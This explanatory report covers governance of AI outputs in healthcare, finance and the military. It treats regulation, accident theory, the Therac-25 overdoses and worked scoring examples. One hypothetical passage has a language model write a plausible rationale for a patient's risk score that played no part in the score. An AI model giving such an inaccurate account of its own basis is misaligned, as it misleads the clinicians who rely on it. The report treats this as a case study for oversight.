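# Governance failures when AI outputs are relied on without oversight of their reasoning: healthcare, defence and finance

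## What regulated sectors require of a decision, and what an AI output supplies

Hospitals, health insurers, armed forces, banks and trading firms make decisions that can injure, kill or ruin people, and rules govern who may make those decisions, on what grounds, and who checks them. Many of these organisations now make some of those decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), software that takes in data about a patient, a borrower or an area of land and produces a score, a label, a suggestion, text or an action. An AI output is anything such a system produces for the organisation. An organisation relies on an output when it acts on it as if it were correct, without separate grounds for believing it.

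Relying on an output without understanding how it was produced can be reasonable. A doctor who reads a potassium level off a laboratory report may never have studied the analyser's chemistry, but other people tested the analyser before the hospital bought it, and the laboratory keeps checking it. Reliance becomes a problem when everyone who acts on an output assumes that someone else has done these checks.

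### Controls built for human decisions

In medicine, controls apply to the clinician, the device and the patient's record. In the United States, a state or other governing body licenses, registers or certifies the people who give care, from physicians to respiratory therapists, and can take a licence away. Before selling a high-risk device, its maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker need only show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clinicians write their findings, decisions and reasons in the patient's record, where the next shift, hospital reviewers or a court can read them.

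Finance has long had rules for the calculation itself, because banks were lending on statistical scores well before anyone called them AI. Law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models among the documents US bank supervisors withdrew when they replaced their guidance on models in April 2026. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes sound practice as testing a model, generally before first use, comparing its outputs with what later happened, watching for deterioration, and having it criticised by independent experts with the standing to force changes ("effective challenge"). Trading controls are blunter. A 2010 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires US brokers to run automatic checks that block orders above preset credit limits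 or outside set ranges of price and size. A lender who refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them, under the federal rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

Military controls centre on the use of force. Lawyers review a new weapon before it enters service to establish whether it could be used lawfully. The law of war then obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Commanders answer for what their subordinates do, including crimes that they should have known about and did nothing to stop. Allies word their policies on AI targeting differently, but The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, finds that they share a single legal basis. The American wording comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon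 Systems* (2023). According to the department's summary, the directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to be shown to work under realistic conditions.

That directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of June 2026, and no reissued text had appeared in public reporting by early December. There is also pressure to review weapons faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order that says lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The order exempts equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, from extensive review.

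These older controls mostly apply to people whom others can question. A junior doctor who wants to send a patient home can explain why, and a senior doctor can question the explanation and disagree. People misreport their own reasons too, sometimes badly, but they risk losing a licence or job, or facing a court martial, if they do. An AI output is a conclusion whose grounds, where they exist, may be in a database, in a vendor's code, or in a test report that nobody on the ward has opened.

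### Five kinds of output

AI outputs differ in how much they leave for a person to do. The table gives an ordinary example of each kind of output from each sector. Most of the healthcare examples come from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA's guidance on software that advises clinicians.

| Kind of output | Healthcare | Finance | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant | Probability that a borrower will default | Probability that an object in drone footage is a military vehicle |
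| Classification | The label "malignant" on an image of a skin lesion | The label "suspected fraud" on a card payment | The label "missile launcher" on an object in a satellite image |
| Recommendation | A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | A proposed credit limit | A proposed order in which to strike targets |
| Text | A draft summary of a radiologist's findings | A draft memo on a loan application | A digest of a week's surveillance reports |
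| Action | An insulin pump changes the dose | A trading program sends an order | A ship's defensive gun fires at an incoming missile |

When an AI system outputs a score, someone still has to decide how high is too high. With a classification, someone has usually chosen the cut-off already, but the label does not show how close the case was to it. A recommendation also includes a judgement about what to do. Text is the hardest output to check, because one fluent paragraph can contain a dozen separate claims, any of which may be wrong. When the output is an action, the system has already acted, so no one can approve the decision first.

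Which controls apply also depends on the kind of output. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude generative AI (software that writes text or makes images) and agentic AI (software that carries out tasks by itself) from their guidance because they consider both too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a default score but not a loan memo drafted by a chatbot, even if the loan officer relies on both equally. For the chatbot, the agencies refer banks to their own risk management. The agencies will not criticise a bank solely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

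Military software is also governed partly by soft guidance. The Pentagon's "responsible AI" tenets come from a 2021 memo, and the review director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog, stressed that the memo lacks the standing of a department instruction. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, covering work such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and helping with tactical decisions. Officials on four projects said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

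### Decision support and automated decisions

Decision support software advises a person who formally makes the decision. In an automated decision, the output takes effect without anyone deciding the particular case. The same output can be used either way. For example, a credit score is decision support when a loan officer considers it before deciding on an application. If the bank's system refuses everyone who scores below 620, the decision is automated, and the only human judgement in it is the earlier choice of 620 as the threshold.

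For healthcare, US law draws this line in some detail, because much depends on it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for clinicians escapes regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or published guidelines.
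3. It supports a professional's judgement about prevention, diagnosis or treatment and does not replace or direct it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails the last condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. It adds that urgency strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software is a device under FDA's oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) is also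 a device.

All four conditions concern what the software's maker intends and builds. A program can meet the fourth condition by displaying everything a doctor needs for an independent review, even on a ward where doctors never have time to do one. Whether the review happens depends on the hospital's staffing and habits, which FDA's guidance does not cover.

Military policy uses a related idea. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the US categorises autonomous weapons mainly by the human operator's part in selecting and engaging targets, though Just Security complains that people routinely confuse the categories. The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each output before it takes effect. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and defends the looser phrase "human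 judgment" on the ground that the accountable choice comes when a person authorises force, before the weapon is deployed. This fairly describes existing weapons, since nobody supervises a missile in flight as they would a trainee. It also means that the person may have exercised judgement before the system produced the output that mattered. Diplomats are arguing over the same point. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a Ukrainian agency's account of Washington Post reporting from September 2026, says the two countries' delegations got a draft United Nations text to drop a requirement that a human verify an AI-selected target before a strike.

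### Four things "the reasoning" can mean

Both the FDA's fourth condition and the military phrase "human judgment" depend on a person being able to find out the basis for an output. That basis is less obvious than it sounds, so a hypothetical example is useful.

A hospital runs a model that estimates, for each patient going home after pneumonia, the chance of an emergency return within 30 days. Patients at 20 percent or above get a home visit from a nurse. Ana, who is 71, scores 9 percent, and the screen adds a line: "Low risk: no emergency admissions in the past year, normal kidney function." The ward doctor reads it and sends her home without a visit. The model is much simpler than most real ones:

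z = −2.3 + 0.8 × (emergency admissions in the past year) + 0.7 × (1 if kidney function is impaired, otherwise 0)

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For Ana both inputs are zero, so z is −2.3 and the risk comes to about 9 percent.

Someone who asks for the reasoning behind that figure might want the input data and their sources, the computation that turned the data into 9 percent, the rationale shown on the screen, or the argument that 9 percent should mean no nurse for this patient. Any of these can be sound while another is faulty.

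The first possible fault is in the data. Suppose Ana had two emergency admissions last year at a hospital in the next county, whose records never reach this one. With the true figure, z rises to −0.7 and her risk to 33 percent, so she should have had her visit. The formula calculated correctly, the line on the screen accurately reports its inputs, and it would be reasonable to withhold a visit from a patient whose risk really was 9 percent. The fault could be found by asking Ana about her admissions, but not by inspecting the formula.

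Now suppose that Ana's record is complete and correct, and that it shows no admissions but impaired kidneys. The model gives z = −1.6, or 17 percent, which is still below the threshold. However, the developers estimated the kidney weight of 0.7 from younger patients. For people of Ana's age at this hospital, the right weight is 1.5, which would put her at 31 percent. The screen correctly shows which facts counted, but the error is in the weight, so the doctor could not discover it by questioning Ana. Someone could find it by comparing the scores of several hundred patients with what later happened to them.

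A rationale can also be faulty when the score is correct. Suppose again that Ana's 9 percent is correct, but a language model, the kind of AI that writes text, wrote the line on the screen: "Low risk: lives with her daughter and takes her medicines reliably." Both statements may be true, but the formula has no input for either. A careful doctor who phones the daughter would be confirming something that played no part in the score. In another case, the same sort of sentence could reassure the doctor about a score that is badly wrong.

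The remaining requirement is a reason to act. The data, formula and displayed line are all in order, and the 9 percent chance of an emergency return is right. But Ana is going home with oxygen equipment she has never used, and this hospital teaches patients to use it during the nurse's visit. A low chance of an emergency return is not a reason to skip that lesson. The Federal Reserve similarly warns that even a sound bank model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it.

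FDA's advice on what software should disclose covers much of this. The advice includes the inputs and their quality requirements, a plain account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, the intended patients and use, and any missing or unexpected values for the individual patient. The last item would have helped Ana only if the system had registered that something was missing, and an admission at another hospital appears in her record as a zero rather than a gap.

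Suppose Ana comes back by ambulance on the ninth day. Her return does not prove the score wrong, since about one in eleven patients with a correct score of 9 percent will return. If the two admissions were missing from her record, though, the score was wrong for her. When an output like this one does harm, the question is whether the model failed or the arrangement around it did. Here, somebody connected the software to records that cover only the county, somebody let the score decide who gets a nurse, and it may have been nobody's job to ask patients where else they had been treated. The hospital can correct Ana's record tonight, but tomorrow another patient's missing admissions will also be counted as zero.

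## How to tell a structural failure from an isolated model error

A model error is an output that is wrong for a particular case. For example, Ana's score of 9 percent was a model error if her record was missing two emergency admissions. A structural failure is harm that occurs because the safeguard meant to catch a foreseeable error was missing or could not work. Most structural failures involve a model error, so finding a wrong output does not show which kind of failure occurred. An error is isolated only if it got past a safeguard that was otherwise sound.

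The remedy depends on which kind of failure occurred. After an isolated error, a hospital can treat the patient, record the miss and keep using the model. If the failure is structural, the hospital also has to fix how it uses and oversees the model, because correcting one patient's record would not help the next patient.

### Four questions

Four questions, which draw on several decades of research into accidents, help to tell them apart:

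1. Was this kind of error foreseeable?
2. Was there a check able to catch it?
3. Would the harm recur after someone corrected this error?
4. Would another competent person in the same post have done the same?

Foreseeability matters because people can't guard against a danger that nobody could have imagined. The psychologist James Reason (2000) separates active failures from latent conditions in *Human error*. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures have built in, such as thin staffing or an alarm that nobody trusts. Reason argues that the exact form of an active failure is hard to predict, but that people can find and remedy latent conditions before anyone gets hurt. The test is therefore whether people could have foreseen that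 kind of error. Anyone could have predicted that some patients would go to a hospital in the next county, even though no one could have known that Ana would be one of them.

Reason pictures an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. Harm gets through when the holes in several slices line up. A check that exists on paper may catch no errors in practice. To catch an error, the person or device checking needs information that would reveal it, and enough time and authority to act. The ward doctor who reads Ana's screen has only the false zero that went into the formula.

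The question about recurrence comes from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whom the engineer Nancy Leveson quotes in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Rasmussen held that years of ordinary pressure to produce more for less can prepare an accident, so that if one trigger does not set it off, another will. Leveson's example is the Union Carbide chemical plant at Bhopal in India. Before the 1984 disaster, the company and its subsidiary had stopped using refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut the workforce. A worker then failed to insert a safety disc before washing out pipes. Leveson thinks some other mistake would eventually have caused the same accident, and a similar leak had occurred the year before with less severe results.

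James Reason observes that the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is involved, and that the best people often make the worst mistakes. If another competent person would have made the same error, dismissing the person who made it does not make it less likely to happen again.

In the clearest structural failures, the answer to every question except the second is yes. When the answers are mixed, as they often are, the second and third questions matter most because they concern the arrangement itself. An unforeseeable error can be excused only once, because anyone who has heard of it can foresee another like it.

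### Where the theorists disagree

After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents", which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises and then criticises. Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems where the parts can interact in ways that nobody planned or can readily understand, and where trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. If those accidents would be catastrophic, he thought, people should not build the system at all. Extra safety devices may only add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

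Dulac and his co-authors accept much of this but find the conclusion too pessimistic, because Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts, and they can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. This seems right, and it keeps the first question usable, because it must be foreseeable only that the system could produce a dangerous output of this sort, not how it would do so.

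Another disagreement is over whether people know about the weakness. Reason says latent conditions may lie dormant for years. In the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied, the weakness was well known. Hot gas escaped through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA engineers had added putty as a further sealant, and the agency came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In an interview, ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), she describes a belief in acceptable risk that formed among the people doing the work and that a wider "culture of production" encouraged. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's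 summary of her book, adds that knowledge was scattered among groups that didn't share it. An investigator who follows Reason therefore looks for weaknesses that nobody has noticed, while one who follows Vaughan reads the minutes of meetings at which people decided to accept known weaknesses.

Leveson objects to explaining accidents as chains of failures. She argues that an accident happens when nothing enforces a limit that the system must stay within. She describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England whose programmers had been told that, if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control where it was. One day a gearbox signalled low oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had barely begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged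 its contents into the air, although every component had worked as specified. The Swiss cheese model fits this accident badly because no barrier broke. Leveson also reports Rasmussen's view that major accidents often come from a steady drift towards danger under cost pressure, rather than from independent failures that happen to coincide. This view differs less from Reason's than it seems to, because Reason also traces latent conditions to management decisions.

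Reason disagrees more sharply with Dulac and colleagues over which organisations to copy. Reason recommends "high reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, where staff constantly rehearse for failure. Dulac and colleagues reply that these are easier cases. Designers made air traffic control safe by dividing the sky into separate sectors with plenty of room between aircraft, and carrier crews in peacetime can delay a landing. Their staff also know almost all the technical details of their work, which few hospitals or banks could claim about a model they bought from a vendor.

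### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine controlled by a small computer, without AI. Its history shows unusually clearly the difference between correcting an error and repairing a structural failure, because *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed it from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger. This beam struck a metal target, and a filter then weakened and evened out the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive a massive overdose. Engineers knew this was the basic hazard of such machines, and the older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks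 to prevent it. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that one person had written. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no justification.

AECL installed eleven radiotherapy machines, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that he had burned her, and he replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated her dose at 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical treatment. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and its engineers told him it could not.

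Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine kept stopping and displaying "no dose". Each time, the operator pressed the key to proceed, which was standard practice. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, redesigned the switch assembly and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". A consultant to the clinic recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked for one that November, but AECL did not fit it. In December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn, and AECL wrote to the hospital that no machine malfunction could have caused it.

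The accidents in Tyler, Texas, finally exposed a software fault. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain, and displayed a dose far below the one prescribed. She pressed the key to proceed. The patient was already trying to get off the table, but the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged. He died five months later. AECL's engineers found no fault, the clinic resumed treatment, and on 11 April the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died three weeks later. She and the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then repeated her keystrokes until they could produce the message at will. If she corrected the letter within about eight seconds, while the machine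 was setting its magnets, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

AECL told clinics to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape over its contacts. The FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a fuller plan, but clinics kept treating patients while AECL and the FDA exchanged drafts. In January 1987 a second patient in Yakima received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April from complications of the overdose. This time the fault was in a counter that could go no higher than 255. On every 256th pass through a routine, the counter rolled over to zero and the program skipped its turntable check. The operator had pressed "set" at that instant.

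The four questions have fairly plain answers for the Therac-25. Designers of older machines had foreseen a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong place and fitted interlocks to prevent it, though the eight-second edit may have been unforeseeable. The Therac-25 had no independent check that could catch this fault. Its dose display was wrong because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors behind it. AECL had no procedure for following up reports of injury. Operators in Hamilton, Tyler and Yakima all pressed the same key after the machine stopped. One testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible.

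The second Yakima overdose is strong evidence of a structural failure because it happened after a repair, although that repair was only temporary. After Tyler, AECL had disabled a key, which dealt with one error. Its quality assurance manager said that the full set of changes, not yet installed, would have prevented the accident. But those changes included a circuit to shut off the beam independently of the software, which would have guarded against errors that nobody had found yet.

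A comparison with the Therac-20 supports the same conclusion. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever new students began to practise on it. He traced this to the error behind the Tyler deaths, which the students were triggering by editing in unusual ways. Because the Therac-20 had independent protective circuits, the error was only a nuisance. Leveson reports in *The Therac-25* (2017) that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

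### An error that is isolated

For contrast, imagine a regional screening programme in which a model and a radiologist each read every chest scan, and the radiologist doesn't see the model's result. In tests on old scans before launch, the model missed 20 in 100 tumours of one rare type, and the radiologists missed 10 in 100. If the misses are independent, both will miss 2 in 100 (0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02). The region has about 50 of these tumours a year, so the programme expects one double miss a year. It publishes that figure and decides in advance that three double misses in a year will trigger a review.

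In March the model misses a patient's tumour because the tumour is smaller than almost any in the training data. The radiologist notices a faint patch but takes it for an old scar. The programme later adds the scan to the routine work of ten other radiologists without telling them, and eight flag it.

This is an isolated error. The programme had foreseen this kind of mistake and measured how often it would happen, a working check existed, and most competent colleagues would have caught the tumour. Another tumour will be missed at some point, but only at the rate the programme accepted beforehand. The patient may still be owed an explanation and compensation. NASA also called a risk acceptable, but it did so because the shuttle kept returning, whereas the screening programme used a test to set its limit before the first scan.

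Now suppose that the radiologists see the model's "clear" label before they read, and that because of automation bias they miss half of the tumours that the model missed. The model misses ten a year, so five now get past both. If the misses were still independent, five or more would occur in only about one year in 300, so a count like that would be good evidence that the second reading had stopped working as a separate check. (Real misses are never quite independent, since a tiny tumour is hard for anyone to see. The programme would do better to count double misses directly in its trial than to multiply.)

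### Objections to the test

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias can undermine any test that begins with foreseeability. Most organisations have a thinly staffed shift or an unanswered memo, and after a death either will look like a cause. James Reason argues that nearly all adverse events involve both active failures and latent conditions. If he is right, finding a latent condition after an accident is very weak evidence that the failure was structural.

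Investigators should rely on evidence that existed before the harm, and should also look at places where the same weakness did no harm. In the Therac-25 case, by the end of November 1985, before the two deaths in Tyler, a physicist had asked AECL almost exactly the right question, and a consultant and a regulator had each called for an independent check on the turntable. The argument for a structural failure is weaker for the very first overdose, though still good. Other Therac-25s had been running since 1983, apparently without incident, so the argument rests on the missing interlocks and on a safety analysis that ignored software errors. The finding should be "isolated error" when there were no earlier warnings, testing before use had covered this sort of case, and the same check went on catching similar errors elsewhere.

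Another worry is that calling a failure structural will excuse people who were careless. Reason cites a finding that some 90 percent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, and he wants organisations to agree on which lapses deserve blame. The fourth question helps to decide this. If one radiologist signs reports without opening the scans, while colleagues with the same workload open every one, the fault is his, although someone should ask why it took so long to notice. A structural finding also does not clear the people responsible for the structure. Any operator would have pressed the same key at Tyler, but that does not excuse what AECL staff told Hager after the first accident there. By his account, they said they knew of no overdoses, when the company had known about Hamilton for months.

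The most difficult objection is that investigators find what they look for. Leveson herself points out that the chain of events behind an accident has no natural beginning, so the "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops, and one who wants someone to blame will stop at a suitable person. In 1995 an American Airlines crew near Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the navigation computer for a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, from the pilot's haste to the lack of a single international standard for navigation databases, and all of them fit the facts. An investigator who prefers structural explanations could choose among them just as freely as one who wants to blame the pilot.

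A definition can settle in advance whether a failure is structural. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) sorts failures of cybersecurity governance into ten causes and defines such a failure as one that originates in governance mechanisms rather than technical controls, so no case in its scheme can count as an isolated model error. The causes are derived from existing literature, and the paper recommends case studies and interviews as the next step.

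Some of their causes are useful prompts for the second question. One is the "governance vacuum", in which staff use an AI tool that falls outside the remit of the IT, security, legal and procurement departments. "Speed asymmetry" is less useful. This is the gap between the minutes an employee needs to adopt a tool and the months or years an institution needs to make a rule about it. They say it produces no specific type of failure but amplifies all the others, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against that. Their comparison of five governance frameworks also contains slips. They list four functions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, then give it full marks for a fifth, "Explain". They rate all five frameworks as partly covering the governance vacuum but conclude that none addresses it.

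Investigators can better guard against finding what they look for by testing what their diagnosis predicts. AECL's theory that a faulty switch caused the overdoses implied that they would stop once it had modified the machines in September 1985, but they continued. A structural diagnosis can fail the same kind of test. If a hospital corrects one error, changes nothing else, and sees no more harm than it expected over a long period of monitored use, the failure was probably not structural.

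### What the case record leaves out

The cases that reach the public are not a representative sample. Calculating a failure rate from six overdoses on eleven machines requires the number of treatments. The Tyler clinic alone had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident, and without similar counts from the other clinics nobody can say how often the machine went wrong. Dulac and colleagues criticise research on "high reliability" organisations on the same grounds, arguing that safety comparisons need accident rates for a particular activity over a common period.

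Many accidents never enter the record. When the Therac-25 accidents happened, US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries to the FDA. In 1989, the head of the GAO told Congress about a study which found that the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals the following year. The figure is far too old to apply today, but fear of liability and lost business, which Leveson and Turner name as a motive for silence, has not gone away.

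The information that becomes public is often incomplete. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25 was never officially investigated, so only part of how AECL developed and managed the software is known. A company may keep its internal inquiry private. Lawsuits can make documents public, but their claims remain allegations until a court rules, and many suits settle first. One Therac-25 suit settled before the lawyers could question the programmer, and Leveson and Turner never learned anything about his background. The family of the second Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, also settled a suit alleging that the overdose had shortened his life.

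These gaps probably make structural failures overrepresented in the record, because repeated harm attracts lawyers, regulators and researchers, while a single missed tumour may be noted only in a hospital's files. Published cases can therefore show how a structural failure works, but not what share of all harm from AI outputs is structural. Structural failures can also be missed, because the first instance may look like an isolated error. The Yakima hospital recorded its first overdose as "cause unknown", and its staff recognised what it was only after the second, a year later.

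## What it means to oversee the reasoning behind an output

To oversee the reasoning behind an output, someone with the power to stop or change a decision has to examine what the output rests on. In Ana's case that could mean her admissions record, the formula, the line on the screen or the grounds for withholding a nurse's visit. A stricter view is that a hospital should not use a model at all if nobody can follow its computation. The argument for that view has three premises:

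1. Anyone who makes a decision that could gravely harm someone must be able to justify it.
2. To justify a decision, a person needs access to the reasons for it.
3. An opaque output, meaning one whose computation nobody can follow, gives no access to reasons.

If all three are true, nobody should rely on an opaque output for such a decision. Hospitals, banks and armed forces already have rules that require a justification for grave decisions. People disagree about whether a justification has to include reasons of this kind, and whether existing methods of explaining outputs can supply them.

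### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Some bioethicists argue that a decision can be justified without access to the reasons behind it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and psychiatrists still cannot explain with confidence why lithium steadies mood. They justify these prescriptions by pointing to patients who took the drug and did better than similar patients who did not. Doctors have also made serious mistakes by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed as much tissue as they could because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that it did not. Researchers also expected large doses of beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped one trial early because the people taking it were developing lung cancer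 and dying more often than those who were not.

On this view, a hospital choosing a model should ask how often it is right compared with the alternatives, since doctors' reasoning is partly opaque too. If a hospital picks a less accurate model so that staff can follow its calculations, some patients' diagnoses will be missed as a result.

These examples refute the premise as it stands, because hardly anyone thinks a doctor who prescribed aspirin in 1950 acted without justification. But a trial supports only the treatment it tested, in the kind of patient who took part, and tests of software have the same limit. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes a model that reads microscope slides of thyroid cells. Researchers gave it scanner images of 100 slides, then smartphone photographs of the same slides. With the scanner images, the model had a 97.8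 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen positive slide above a randomly chosen negative one. With the photographs, the chance was 89.5 percent, which rose to 96.0 percent when the researchers added colour variation to the training images. The margins of error are wide with only 100 slides, but the cells were identical, so any loss came from the camera. A clinic that bought the model because of the scanner result and then used phones would be relying on an accuracy that nobody had measured at that clinic.

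Knowing something about how a model works can help people predict where it will fail. Someone who knew that the slide reader was sensitive to colour, and not just its test score, could have predicted trouble with phones without running another test.

Testing a model by its results alone is sometimes dangerous. A neural network trained on hospital records ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true of the patients in the records, because hospitals had sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have withdrawn the care that made the score correct. Opponents of mandatory explanations reply that the network accurately predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would lie in using it for a different question. They would limit each model to the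 exact decision it has been tested for. That is a good rule, but fully testing this decision would have involved sending asthmatic patients home. If the model had shown its weight for asthma, a doctor could have spotted the problem by reading it.

Accuracy is also not enough when the person affected is owed a reason. A lender that must give specific reasons for refusing credit cannot meet that duty by reporting how often its model is right.

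An accurate model can also fail to help because people ignore it. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a randomised trial in which software listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to a probable cardiac arrest, without explaining why. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. Hildt thinks the lack of an explanation may have contributed, but nobody has studied why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts, and frequent false alarms could also be the reason.

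An organisation can justify relying on an opaque output only if someone has tested the model on the same kind of case, with the same equipment and for the same decision, and nobody is owed the reasons. Much real use does not meet these conditions, which is why people turn to explanations.

### Models that people can follow

The simplest remedy for opacity is to use a model whose reasoning people can follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models instead of trying to explain black-box models afterwards. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) favour research in the same direction for language models.

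Ana's formula is an interpretable model because a nurse with a calculator could reproduce any score it gives. Short decision trees and points-based scoring rules can also be worked through by hand. In each case the model itself is the explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the computation.

But a reader who can see every weight may still not know whether the weights are right. The kidney weight in the pneumonia formula was visible, yet it was wrong for people of Ana's age. A formula with 400 terms is also too long to follow in practice, even if a person could read it in principle.

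No short formula can handle images or free text well enough. Some researchers have trained language models with most of their internal connections set to zero, which makes the remaining circuits easier to trace. These models perform worse than ordinary models of the same size, and Barez and colleagues consider it impractical for now to make them large enough to match ordinary models' performance. A hospital that wants software to draft its discharge notes therefore has to choose among opaque systems.

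### Attributions for a single output

When a model is opaque, a second program can estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output. This estimate is called a feature attribution. One widely used method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that a loan applicant will default, using only whether the applicant's credit record shows missed payments and whether they are using most of their credit card limit.

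| Missed payments | Heavy card use | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 6% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% |

The bank refuses anyone who scores above 12 percent. Daniel's record shows both problems, so his score is 18 percent and the bank refuses him. His score is 14 percentage points higher than that of an applicant with neither problem, and the attribution has to divide that difference between the two inputs.

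The effect of missed payments depends on what else is in the record. They raise the estimate from 4 to 10 percent (6 points) without heavy card use and from 6 to 18 percent (12 points) with it, so the method assigns them the average, 9 points. Heavy card use adds 2 points without missed payments and 8 with them, so its average is 5. The two averages add up to 14 points, the full rise from 4 to 18 percent, and the loan officer's screen reads "missed payments +9, card use +5".

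Now suppose that the missed payments belong to another man with the same name, and that a credit agency has merged their files. Daniel's correct score is 6 percent, and the bank should have lent him the money. The attribution is still right, because the missed payments on the record did contribute 9 points, and a perfect explanation of the model would have shown the same. The error is in the data, which an attribution does not check.

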